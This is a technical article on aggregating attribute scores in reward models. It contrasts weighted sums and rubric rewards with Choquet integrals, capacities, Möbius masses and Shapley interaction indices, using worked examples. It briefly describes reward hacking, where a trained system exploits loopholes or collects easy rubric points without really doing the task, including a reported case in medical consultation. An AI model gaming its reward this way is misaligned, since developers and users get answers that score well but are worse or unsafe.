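# Choquet-integral utility functions for modelling interactions between attributes in reward models

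## Reward models and the weighted sum

A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single score. Developers train it on preference data, mostly records of which of two answers a person preferred, and then use its scores to train an AI system, such as a chatbot, to produce higher-scoring answers. An answer can be correct but unsafe, or safe but hard to follow, so the score has to trade off several qualities against each other. Some developers make this trade-off visible by scoring each named quality, or attribute, separately and then combining the scores, most often as a weighted sum. The Choquet integral can also combine them, and it lets two attributes together count for more or less than the sum of their separate contributions. Whether it is worth the added complexity depends on what the weighted sum gets wrong.

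### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this training method in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling answers and rating them with the reward model. The reward is learned rather than written by hand because, for jobs such as helping in a household, nobody knows how to specify success as a formula (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Hand-written rewards also invite reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole that earns a high reward without doing the task.

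An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. To get from such marks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives it in two equivalent forms. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt:

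P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.50 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects the formula to noise by giving each answer a hidden value and adding a random disturbance, so the better answer does not always win. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and adding five points to every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

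In Lambert's account, the standard reward model is a language model with a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. During training the model scores both answers of a pair, and the loss for the pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer two points higher and 2.13 if it scores that answer two points lower, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Most preference tuning still relies on models of this type, according to Lambert, although *RRC* (2026) lists a second mainstream type, generative reward models, which write their judgements in words.

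### ArmoRM: attribute scores first, then weights

A reward model trained only on comparisons produces a score without showing what contributed to it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high score that came 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Someone who could see this breakdown would know that the model favours long answers, and could correct it. The paper's model, ArmoRM, is the best-known early attempt to build a reward from named parts.

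Wang and colleagues froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model of 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 attribute ratings from its internal state. The attributes include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty, verbosity, safety and several for computer code. Ratings keep information that comparisons lose, since a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 yields the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, including 0 to 4, 1 to 10, and true or false, so the researchers mapped them all linearly onto the range from 0 to 1.

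A second, smaller network then takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. It is meant to give safety a large weight when the prompt is likely to draw out unsafe answers, and helpfulness a large weight when the prompt asks for help with mathematics. The final reward is the weighted sum of the attribute scores. Wang and colleagues trained this network on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, multiplying the rewards by a learned factor that started at 100. The factor matters because ArmoRM's raw rewards are close together. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the insides of reward models, reports typical gaps between paired answers of 0.02 to 0.10 units, against 4 to 10 for a model with a single output. Without rescaling, a gap of 0.05 would mean a preference probability of 51%.

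Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights would have passed that bias on to the total. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, chosen so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The reward is still a weighted sum of the original scores, but the correction lowers the weight on verbosity.

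On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, ArmoRM scored 89.0 in June 2024. The Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM improved on the Bradley-Terry model in difficult chat (from 65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), but fell from 99.4 to 96.9 in ordinary chat. The comparison includes no version with fixed weights, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompt-dependent weights from that of the additional rating data. The results show that splitting a reward into named parts need not reduce accuracy.

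### Rubric rewards

More recent work often writes the attributes down in plain language, prompt by prompt. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging an answer, a device that Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace to educational measurement. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal for medicine and science. For each prompt, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria, working from a reference answer. A second language model, the judge, then checked a new answer against each criterion and returned 1 if the answer met it and 0 if not. With cⱼ for the verdict on criterion j and wⱼ for its weight, the reward is a normalised weighted sum:

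reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria had a weight of 0.9 and were worded so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty.

The paper by Gunjal and colleagues is cited for gains of up to 31% on the medical benchmark HealthBench over a judge without a rubric. Those gains come from a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall rating, so no explicit formula combines the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that this variant performed better than the weighted sum. They warned that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, though they are easier to interpret.

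The weighted sum has stayed in use regardless. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, present it as the general form of a rubric reward. They compare nine ways to construct rewards, give the normalised version for two, and note that it may miss interactions among criteria. Their survey does not count how often people use each method. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues called linear aggregation the default, which becomes a weighted sum whenever the task specifies importance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) likewise describes the weighted sum as the most common choice. New methods still build on it, including *RAR^2* (2026), on the reliability of rubrics, and *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely.

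### Compensation

A weighted sum gives each attribute a fixed weight, whatever the values of the others. A gain on one attribute can therefore always offset a loss on another, as long as the first score has room to rise. This property is called compensation. If safety has weight 0.45 and correctness 0.40, a gain of 0.1125 on correctness exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 on safety, whether the answer is dangerous or harmless.

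Take two answers to one prompt, scored from 0 to 1 on three attributes.

| | Correct | Safe | Clear | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | |
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.600 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.585 |

Moving from B to A loses 0.135 on safety but gains 0.120 on correctness and 0.030 on clarity. A scores 0.015 higher overall, although safety has the largest weight. A reader may still prefer B because A is unsafe, and may feel that clear prose doesn't make up for that. If anything, the clarity makes the unsafe advice easier to follow.

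Changing the weights can correct the ranking of A and B, but it can misrank another pair. With 0.35 for correctness and 0.50 for safety, A falls to 0.570 while B stays at 0.585. Suppose two more answers to the same prompt have scores (0.9, 0.7, 0.7) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.5). The first differs from the second by exactly the amounts by which A differs from B, but both are reasonably safe, so a reader could sensibly choose the first for its correctness. No weighted sum can match this reader's preferences on both pairs, because it ranks two answers only by the differences between their scores. Prompt-dependent weights like ArmoRM's do not help, since all four answers respond to one prompt and get the same weights.

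Rubrics have the same problem on a larger scale. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, a rubric with two essential criteria, one important criterion and two optional ones has a maximum of 3.3 points. An answer that meets only the two essential criteria earns 2.0 points, or 0.61 of the maximum, while an answer that fails one essential criterion but meets all the others earns 0.70. This gives the system a strong incentive during training to collect the easy points, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that this happens in medical consultation.

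Some developers respond with gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) objects that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", and sets the content reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but below 1. *RUBAS* imposes a penalty score on a whole dimension when an answer violates a strict criterion within it. Gates stop compensation, but crudely. In the example, if safety is the only essential attribute, the first rule reduces A to zero and leaves B at 0.585, as the reader wanted. If correctness is also essential, B drops to zero too, because it has two partial scores, and the rule no longer ranks B above A. The reward also jumps at the threshold, since an answer with a safety score of 0.49 gets nothing, while one with 0.50 can keep its full reward.

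### The case for a Choquet integral

A function between the sum and the gate seems to be missing, one that gradually gives less credit for correctness as safety falls. A Choquet integral can do this. It uses a capacity, a function that assigns a weight from 0 to 1 to every set of attributes, not just to each single attribute. Adding an attribute to a set never lowers the set's weight. The argument for using a Choquet integral in a reward model has six premises, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

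1. **Attributes interact.** The worth of a gain on one attribute depends on the level of another. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) makes a similar assumption about rubrics, whose criteria can depend on each other while the usual sum scores them independently. If attributes do not interact, the weighted sum is adequate and simpler.

2. **Better is never worse on any attribute.** Raising one score while the others stay put must not lower the total. For correctness this is hard to dispute. Verbosity is a different matter, as ArmoRM's deduction for it shows.

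3. **Scores share a scale.** A safety score of 0.6 has to mean as much as a correctness score of 0.6, or comparing the two is empty. Fan and colleagues measured, for each criterion, the gap between a judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that do not. The gap varied across criteria, so equal weights did not give equal influence. Nor was the cure simple: when they used the true labels to equalise the gaps, the share of answer groups in fully correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset.

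4. **The data determine the interactions.** A comparison reveals only which total is higher. A preference for B over A fits a heavier weight on safety just as well as it fits an interaction between safety and correctness, and it takes something like the second pair of answers to tell these apart. Preference data may or may not contain enough such pairs.

5. **Attributes are few.** Three attributes form 8 sets, counting the empty one. ArmoRM's 19 form 524,288.

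6. **One capacity serves all prompts.** Wang and colleagues made ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt because they considered fixed ones too rigid, and Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each. If single weights have to change with the prompt, the interactions between attributes may have to change as well.

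## Capacities and the Choquet integral

A capacity represents interactions between attributes through the differences between a set's weight and the weights of its members. The Choquet integral combines these weights with an answer's attribute scores to give a total score.

### Weights for sets

A capacity μ meets three conditions, which Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, states under the later name "fuzzy measure":

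- The empty set has weight 0.
- The set of all attributes has weight 1.
- Adding an attribute to a set never lowers the set's weight.

Nothing requires the weight of a set to equal the sum of its members' weights. Take the three attributes of the earlier example, with c for correct, s for safe and l for clear, and an illustrative capacity:

| Set | c | s | l | c, s | c, l | s, l | c, s, l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
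| μ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Grabisch and Labreuche (2010) explain in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals in multi-criteria* that the weight μ(S) is the total score of an answer that scores 1 on every attribute in S and 0 on all the others. An answer that is perfectly correct but dangerous and unreadable gets 0.3. One that is correct and safe but unreadable gets 0.9, well above the 0.3 + 0.3 for correctness and safety separately, so these two attributes complement each other. Correctness and clarity together get 0.4, less than the 0.5 their separate weights add up to, so they are mild substitutes. The weight of safety and clarity together equals the sum of their separate weights.

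### From set weights to a total

Most answers have attribute scores between 0 and 1. To score such an answer, we sort its attribute scores from lowest to highest and divide them into layers, each weighted by the capacity μ of the set of attributes that reach it. Answer A has 0.9 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for clarity. All three attributes reach 0.3, so the bottom layer has height 0.3 and the weight of the full set. Correctness and clarity both reach 0.7, so the next layer has height 0.4 and weight μ(c, l). Only correctness reaches 0.9, so the top layer has height 0.2 and weight μ(c).

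A: 0.3 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.30 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.52.

Answer B has 0.6 for correctness, 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for clarity. All three reach 0.5, and correctness and safety share the remaining 0.1:

B: 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59.

For n attributes, number them so that x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and let Sᵢ be the set of attributes from number i upwards. The Choquet integral in its sorted form is

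total = x₁ · μ(S₁) + (x₂ − x₁) · μ(S₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) · μ(Sₙ).

The Choquet integral is an integral in the ordinary sense. For each threshold t from 0 to 1, it takes the weight of the set of attributes that score at least t, and it averages these weights over all t.

The weighted sum put A ahead by 0.015, and the Choquet integral puts B ahead by 0.07. A weighted sum with weights 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 gives A and B the same totals as the Choquet integral, so this pair alone does not show that the Choquet integral is needed. The other pair from the earlier example is a harder test. It adds 0.4 to the safety scores of A and B, giving A′ (0.9, 0.7, 0.7) and B′ (0.6, 1.0, 0.5). The reader preferred B to A but A′ to B′, and no weighted sum can agree with both choices.

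A′: 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.76.

B′: 0.5 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.71.

The same capacity gets both pairs right. It can do so because the value of a point of correctness depends on which attributes score higher than correctness does. If H is the set of those attributes, correctness counts at the rate μ(H with c) − μ(H):

| Attributes scoring higher than correctness | Rate for correctness |
|---|---|
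| none | 0.3 |
| clarity | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| safety | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| safety and clarity | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Each additional point of correctness raises the utility by 0.5 or 0.6 while correctness is below safety, but only by 0.3 or 0.2 once it is above. This allows partial compensation, which neither the weighted sum nor the gate could provide.

### Möbius masses

The weights in a capacity overlap, since the 0.9 for correctness and safety together includes what each of them earns alone. Möbius masses separate the parts. The mass m(S) is the part of a set's weight that none of its smaller subsets accounts for, so

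m(S) = μ(S) − the sum of the masses of all smaller subsets of S.

For a single attribute the mass equals the weight: 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. For pairs, subtract the single masses:

- m(c, s) = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3
- m(c, l) = 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1
- m(s, l) = 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0

The six masses so far add up to 1, which is the weight of the full set, so m(c, s, l) = 0. A capacity with no mass on any set larger than a pair is 2-additive. A mass can be negative even though a weight cannot.

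With the masses, the integral needs no sorting:

total = the sum, over all non-empty sets T, of m(T) times the lowest score in T.

For answer A this gives

0.3 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 − 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.52,

as before. The rising threshold shows why the two forms agree. At any level, the weight of the set of attributes still in play is the sum of the masses of its subsets. A set T remains among those subsets until the threshold passes the lowest score in T. Its mass therefore counts over a stretch exactly as long as that lowest score.

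This form makes the interactions easy to read. The term 0.3 · min(correctness, safety) increases with correctness only up to the level of safety. It contributes 0.09 to A, whose safety is well below its correctness of 0.9, and 0.18 to B. Without that term, A would lead B by 0.43 to 0.41.

### Why a better score never lowers the total

The proof uses the sorted form, regrouped so that each score appears once:

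total = x₁ · [μ(S₁) − μ(S₂)] + x₂ · [μ(S₂) − μ(S₃)] + … + xₙ · μ(Sₙ).

1. Each set Sᵢ contains the next set, Sᵢ₊₁. A capacity never gives the larger set less weight, so no bracket is negative, and neither is the final factor μ(Sₙ).
2. Raise one score, but not so far that it overtakes another. The order stays the same, and the total changes by the increase times that attribute's factor, which is at least 0.
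3. Suppose the rising score draws level with another. The two attributes can now stand in either order, and both orders give the same total, because they differ only in the set attached to a layer of height zero. Swap the two and carry on. The factors for the new order are not negative either.
4. If several scores rise, raise them one at a time.

As A's safety score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, where it equals the clarity score, the total increases by 0.6 per unit of safety, from 0.52 to 0.76. The rate stays at 0.6 until safety equals correctness at 0.9, where the total is 0.88. Above 0.9 the rate falls to 0.3, and the total reaches 0.91 when safety is 1.0.

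The condition on the capacity is also necessary. If adding an attribute to a set lowered the set's weight, an answer that was perfect on the attributes in the set and scored zero on all others would lose points by becoming perfect on the added attribute. Even when the condition holds, an improvement earns nothing if its factor is zero.

### Special cases

Several familiar ways of combining scores are Choquet integrals with particular capacities.

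| Capacity | Resulting total | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each set weighs the sum of its members (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | weighted mean | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Only the full set has any weight | minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Every non-empty set weighs 1 | maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| One attribute weighs 0.2, any two 0.5, all three 1 | ordered weighted average | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The Choquet integral includes the weighted mean, a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, as a special case. If the attributes do not interact, the masses of all sets with more than one attribute are zero, and the integral reduces to a weighted mean.

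An ordered weighted average assigns its weights to the ranks of the scores instead of to the attributes. In the table, the lowest score gets weight 0.5, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.2. Marichal credits the idea to Yager (1988) and states that a Choquet integral treats all attributes alike only if it has this form. The median is an ordered weighted average. None of these averages can give safety more weight than clarity.

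A capacity can also make one attribute a veto, which Grabisch and Labreuche define as an attribute whose score the total never exceeds. An attribute is a veto exactly when every set without it has weight 0. With safety as a veto, A can get no more than 0.3, however correct it is. A veto removes the gate's jump between safety scores of 0.49 and 0.50, because two answers that differ only in this way have totals at most 0.01 apart. The veto is more lenient than the gate, though, since the 0.49 answer can still get a total of up to 0.49.

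### What the shape allows and rules out

The Choquet integral is continuous, so a small change in a score changes the total only slightly. For any fixed order of the scores, the integral is a weighted sum. Three attributes have six possible orders, so the function consists of six weighted sums, one for each order, and neighbouring sums agree where two scores are equal. The total always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so if every score is t, the total is t.

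Changing the units of all attributes together also changes the total in the same way. If every score is doubled and then increased by 3, so is the total. Adding a constant to every score of every answer therefore leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Rescaling only one attribute, however, can change which score is lowest, so the attributes need a common scale.

A Choquet integral cannot represent some preferences. Moving every score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds exactly as much value as moving every score from 0.8 to 0.9, so the integral has no diminishing returns to overall quality. Diminishing returns have to come from the marginal utility functions that produce the scores. The rate at which the integral rises with each score changes only where two scores cross, never at a fixed level. A Choquet integral on those scores therefore cannot represent someone who stops caring about safety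 once it passes 0.8, whatever the other scores are.

### Two relatives: the Sugeno integral and the multilinear extension

The Sugeno integral uses a capacity too, but replaces multiplication and addition by minimum and maximum. With the scores sorted as before,

Sugeno total = the largest of min(x₁, μ(S₁)), min(x₂, μ(S₂)), …, min(xₙ, μ(Sₙ)).

Answer A gets the largest of min(0.3, 1), min(0.7, 0.4) and min(0.9, 0.3), which is 0.4. B gets 0.6. The calculation only compares numbers, so it suits ratings with a meaningful order but no meaningful distances, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral*, call the Sugeno integral the qualitative counterpart of the Choquet integral. They interpret the total as high exactly when every attribute in some important set has a high score. They consider the Sugeno integral close to decision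 trees and rules, whereas the Choquet integral generalises linear models.

The Sugeno integral's drawback as a reward is that it can stay the same when attribute scores improve. If A's correctness rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and its safety from 0.3 to 0.4, the Sugeno total is still 0.4, while the Choquet total rises from 0.52 to 0.61. A reward with flat stretches like this doesn't reinforce small improvements during training. But if the attribute scores are only ordinal, the differences between them have no meaning, and the Choquet integral's extra sensitivity depends on those differences.

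The multilinear extension keeps the Möbius masses but multiplies the scores in each set instead of taking the lowest:

multilinear total = the sum, over all non-empty sets T, of m(T) times the product of the scores in T.

The multilinear total agrees with the Choquet integral when every score is 0 or 1 and differs in between. It gives A 0.518 and B 0.538, which keeps the same order but shrinks the gap from 0.07 to 0.02. To see the difference, suppose each attribute passes a test with probability equal to its score. The expected weight of the set that passes is the multilinear total if the tests are independent, and the Choquet total if all attributes are tested against one shared random threshold.

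The all-or-nothing answers are the corners of a cube, and the capacity fixes the total at each of the 8 corners. For answers inside the cube, the multilinear extension blends all 8 values, while the Choquet integral uses only 4. For answer A, these are the values at the corners for the empty set, {c}, {c, l} and the full set. Grabisch and Labreuche argue for the Choquet integral on the grounds that, among linear interpolations that use as few corners as possible, it is the only one whose formula needs no constant terms.

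The multilinear extension has no kinks where two scores are equal, which is convenient for gradient training, and on scores from 0 to 1 it never falls when an attribute improves. However, it does not always return t when every score is t. An answer with 0.5 on all three attributes gets 0.45, the plain average of the eight weights. A developer who wants that answer to score 0.5 overall has a reason to prefer the Choquet integral.

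### What one has to believe to use it

Many functions are monotone and allow interactions, so it helps to have a reason for choosing the Choquet integral. Marichal gives a characterisation that goes back to the economist David Schmeidler. A function of n scores is a Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it meets three axioms.

**Monotonicity.** Raising scores never lowers the total.

**Normalisation.** An answer with 1 on every attribute gets a total of 1. This only fixes the unit.

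**Comonotonic additivity.** Two lists of scores are comonotonic if no attribute scores higher than another in one list and lower in the other. Either list may contain ties. For such lists, adding the scores attribute by attribute and then computing the total must give the same result as computing each list's total and adding the two.

The sorted form follows almost entirely from the third axiom. Answer A is the sum of three comonotonic lists, or layers, in the order correct, safe, clear: (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0, 0). By the axiom, A's total is the sum of their totals. Each layer is a multiple of an all-or-nothing answer, and additivity and monotonicity together imply that its total scales with the multiple. Writing μ for the totals of the all-or-nothing answers then gives the sorted form, with one term per layer. The set of attributes with nonzero scores in each layer is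 contained in the set for the layer before, and *A note on comonotonic additivity* (2009) shows that the axiom amounts to additivity along such chains of sets.

The axiom does not apply to lists that rank attributes in opposite ways, which leaves room for attributes to interact. In the running example, the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each have a total of 0.3, but their sum, (1, 1, 0), has a total of 0.9. Full additivity would require that total to be 0.6 and would allow only the weighted mean.

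Monotonicity is easy to defend for an attribute like correctness. The Choquet integral's main assumption is that trade-offs between attributes stay constant as long as the order of their scores does. This is a convenient assumption about human judgement, and people could well violate it, for example by treating a drop in safety from 0.3 to 0.1 as far worse than a drop from 0.5 to 0.3.

Labreuche and Grabisch (2018), in *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales in multicriteria decision*, derive the same function by starting from the information a decision maker can supply. One of their axioms is that the total must be linear in the set weights. They argue that if two decision makers settle on the average of their capacities, the resulting total should be the average of their totals. Linearity is also useful in practice because, when the attribute scores are known, every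 total is a linear expression in the unknown weights.

### From potential theory to decision aid

The name "capacity" comes from physics, where it means the amount of electric charge a body can hold. *Theory of capacities* (Choquet, 1954, often dated to 1953) developed a general mathematical theory from this idea. The classical capacities it started from satisfy strong subadditivity, which implies that two sets with no shared elements never weigh more together than the sum of their separate weights. For attributes, this would allow substitutes but not complements. The capacities used for decisions drop this requirement and keep only monotonicity, so they allow the running example, which assigns 0.9 to correctness and safety together.

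Decision theorists adopted the integral in the 1980s. Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, proved the characterisation by comonotonic additivity for functions on arbitrary sets, assuming continuity instead of the monotonicity assumed in the version above. The intended use was choice under uncertainty, where events replace attributes and payoffs replace scores. For example, a person who distrusts an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls may give each colour a weight of 0.4, even though one of them is certain to be drawn. A capacity can represent these weights, whereas ordinary probabilities would have to sum to 1.

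In multicriteria decision aid, which helps people choose between options judged on several criteria, work with the Choquet integral began around 1990. Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, explain its appeal with the example of a university director who selects students for a management course by their marks, from 0 to 20, in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among students with 16 in mathematics, the director prefers one with 11 in statistics and 9 in languages to one with 13 in statistics and 7 in languages, because a student strong in mathematics is usually good at statistics too. Among students with only 6 in mathematics, the director prefers the one with 13 in statistics and 7 in languages, because these students lack a scientific skill. No weighted sum fits both choices, but the Choquet integral does with a capacity of 0.4 for mathematics, 0.4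 for statistics, 0.5 for the two together and 0.7 for statistics with languages. The preferred student then scores 12.0 against 11.2 in the first case and 9.1 against 8.9 in the second.

Early applications, most of them in Japan, relied on intuition and experiment. A table of set weights is hard to interpret when there are more than a few criteria, and users wanted to know how much each criterion mattered overall and which pairs interacted. Murofushi proposed the Shapley value as a measure of importance in 1992 and, with Soneda, an index of interaction in 1993. Grabisch and Labreuche suggest that these two ideas gave the field its theoretical basis.

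## Importance, complementarity and substitution as numbers

Two indices summarize a capacity's set weights. The importance index gives each attribute a number, and the interaction index gives each pair of attributes a number that is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

### Importance as an average contribution

The rate for correctness in the running example depends on which attributes score higher: 0.3 for none, 0.2 for clarity, 0.6 for safety and 0.5 for both. The importance of correctness is the average of these rates over the six possible orders of the three scores. Correctness comes top in two orders, bottom in two, and in the middle in two, once below safety and once below clarity:

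importance of correctness = (2 · 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 2 · 0.5) / 6 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 0.45 for safety and 0.15 for clarity. For n attributes, with |S| for the number of attributes in S,

importance of i = the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [μ(S with i) − μ(S)].

The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the attributes in S score higher than i.

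This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a common method for explaining trained models, is also based on it. *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, by Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues, explains the value through shared costs. Customers join a service one at a time, and each pays the extra cost of being added, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. The payments add up to the total cost, and the importances sum to 1 for the same reason.

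Möbius masses make the calculation shorter, because the Shapley value divides each set's mass equally among its members:

importance of i = the sum, over all sets T that contain i, of m(T) / |T|.

Adding correctness's own 0.3, half of the 0.3 it shares with safety, and half of the −0.1 it shares with clarity again gives an importance of 0.40. Its weight alone, μ(c) = 0.3, understates its importance because much of its value appears only alongside safety.

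The importances 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 are also the weights of the original weighted sum, which put answer A ahead of answer B by 0.015. The weighted sum and the Choquet integral therefore give each attribute the same average importance, and the Choquet integral puts B ahead only because of the interactions.

Under monotonicity, adding an attribute never lowers a set's weight, so an attribute has zero importance only if it never contributes anything. This would not hold without monotonicity. Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, give the example of room temperature, which improves comfort up to about 23 °C and reduces it beyond that. The gains and losses can cancel, leaving temperature with an average effect near zero although it clearly matters.

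### The interaction index

With only two attributes, their interaction is the pair's weight minus its members' separate weights. With a third attribute, the difference may depend on whether that attribute is present, so Murofushi and Soneda's index averages over the possibilities:

interaction of i and j = the sum, over all sets K without i and j, of |K|! · (n − |K| − 2)! / (n − 1)! · [μ(K with i and j) − μ(K with i) − μ(K with j) + μ(K)].

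The bracket compares what i and j jointly add to K with the sum of what each adds separately. For three attributes, K is either empty or contains only the third attribute, and each case has weight 1/2.

| Pair | Third attribute absent | Third attribute present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, safe | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3 | +0.3 |
| correct, clear | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.9 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
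| safe, clear | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 | 1 − 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0 | 0 |

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) derives the factorials from a sampling rule. Each of the other attributes enters K independently with probability p, and the expected value of the bracket is then averaged over all p from 0 to 1. This gives every size of K the same total weight, however many sets of that size there are.

In terms of masses, the index is

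interaction of i and j = the sum, over all sets T that contain both, of m(T) / (|T| − 1).

The interaction index of two attributes is the change in one attribute's importance when the other becomes available, and it is the same whichever attribute's importance is measured. Without safety, correctness adds 0.3 to the empty set and 0.2 to clarity, an average of 0.25. With safety present, it adds 0.6 to safety alone and 0.5 to safety and clarity together, an average of 0.55. The interaction index of correctness and safety is the difference, 0.30.

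In 1997, Grabisch extended the index to sets of any size. For a single attribute, it equals the Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens showed in 1999 that a short list of axioms determines the index uniquely. *Interaction indices for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2019) lists these axioms. The index must be linear in the capacity and treat all attributes alike, and the importances must sum to the weight of the full set. An attribute that adds the same amount to every set must not interact with any other. The last axiom is the relation just shown for correctness and safety, stated for sets of any size.

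### Capacities limited to pairs

The indices for single attributes and pairs do not determine a capacity in general, because larger sets can also have nonzero masses. Grabisch (1997) proposed limiting the size of the sets with nonzero mass. A capacity is k-additive if its masses are zero for all sets of more than k attributes and nonzero for at least one set of exactly k. A 1-additive capacity gives a weighted mean, and the running example is 2-additive. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that setting the interaction indices of all larger sets to zero, instead of their masses, gives the same functions.

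For the 19 attributes in ArmoRM, a 2-additive capacity has 190 masses, whereas a general one has 524,287. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) stops at pairs partly because a general capacity, with its many more masses, would overfit the small groups of patients available.

In a 2-additive capacity, a pair's interaction index equals its mass. The lower of two scores is their average minus half the gap between them, and substituting this into the Möbius form of the integral gives the formula that Mayag, in *A clear and robust interpretation of interactions*, uses:

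total = the sum of importance × score over all attributes, minus half the sum of interaction × gap over all pairs.

The gap is the absolute difference between the pair's scores. For A the weighted sum is 0.600. Correctness and safety are 0.6 apart, and correctness and clarity 0.2 apart, so

A: 0.600 − ½ · (0.3 · 0.6 − 0.1 · 0.2) = 0.600 − 0.080 = 0.520.

B: 0.585 − ½ · (0.3 · 0 − 0.1 · 0.1) = 0.585 + 0.005 = 0.590.

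Unequal scores lower the utility when the attributes are complements and raise it when they are substitutes. A loses 0.090 because its correctness score is much higher than its safety score, and gains back 0.010 because its correctness score is higher than its clarity score.

The interactions cannot be arbitrarily large, because an improvement must never lower the total. An attribute's score rises at the slowest rate when it is above all its complements, where a further increase widens gaps that cost points, and below all its substitutes, where an increase closes gaps that earn them. That slowest rate is its importance minus half the sum of its absolute interactions. The condition for monotonicity is therefore

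importance of i ≥ half the sum of the absolute interactions of i with all other attributes.

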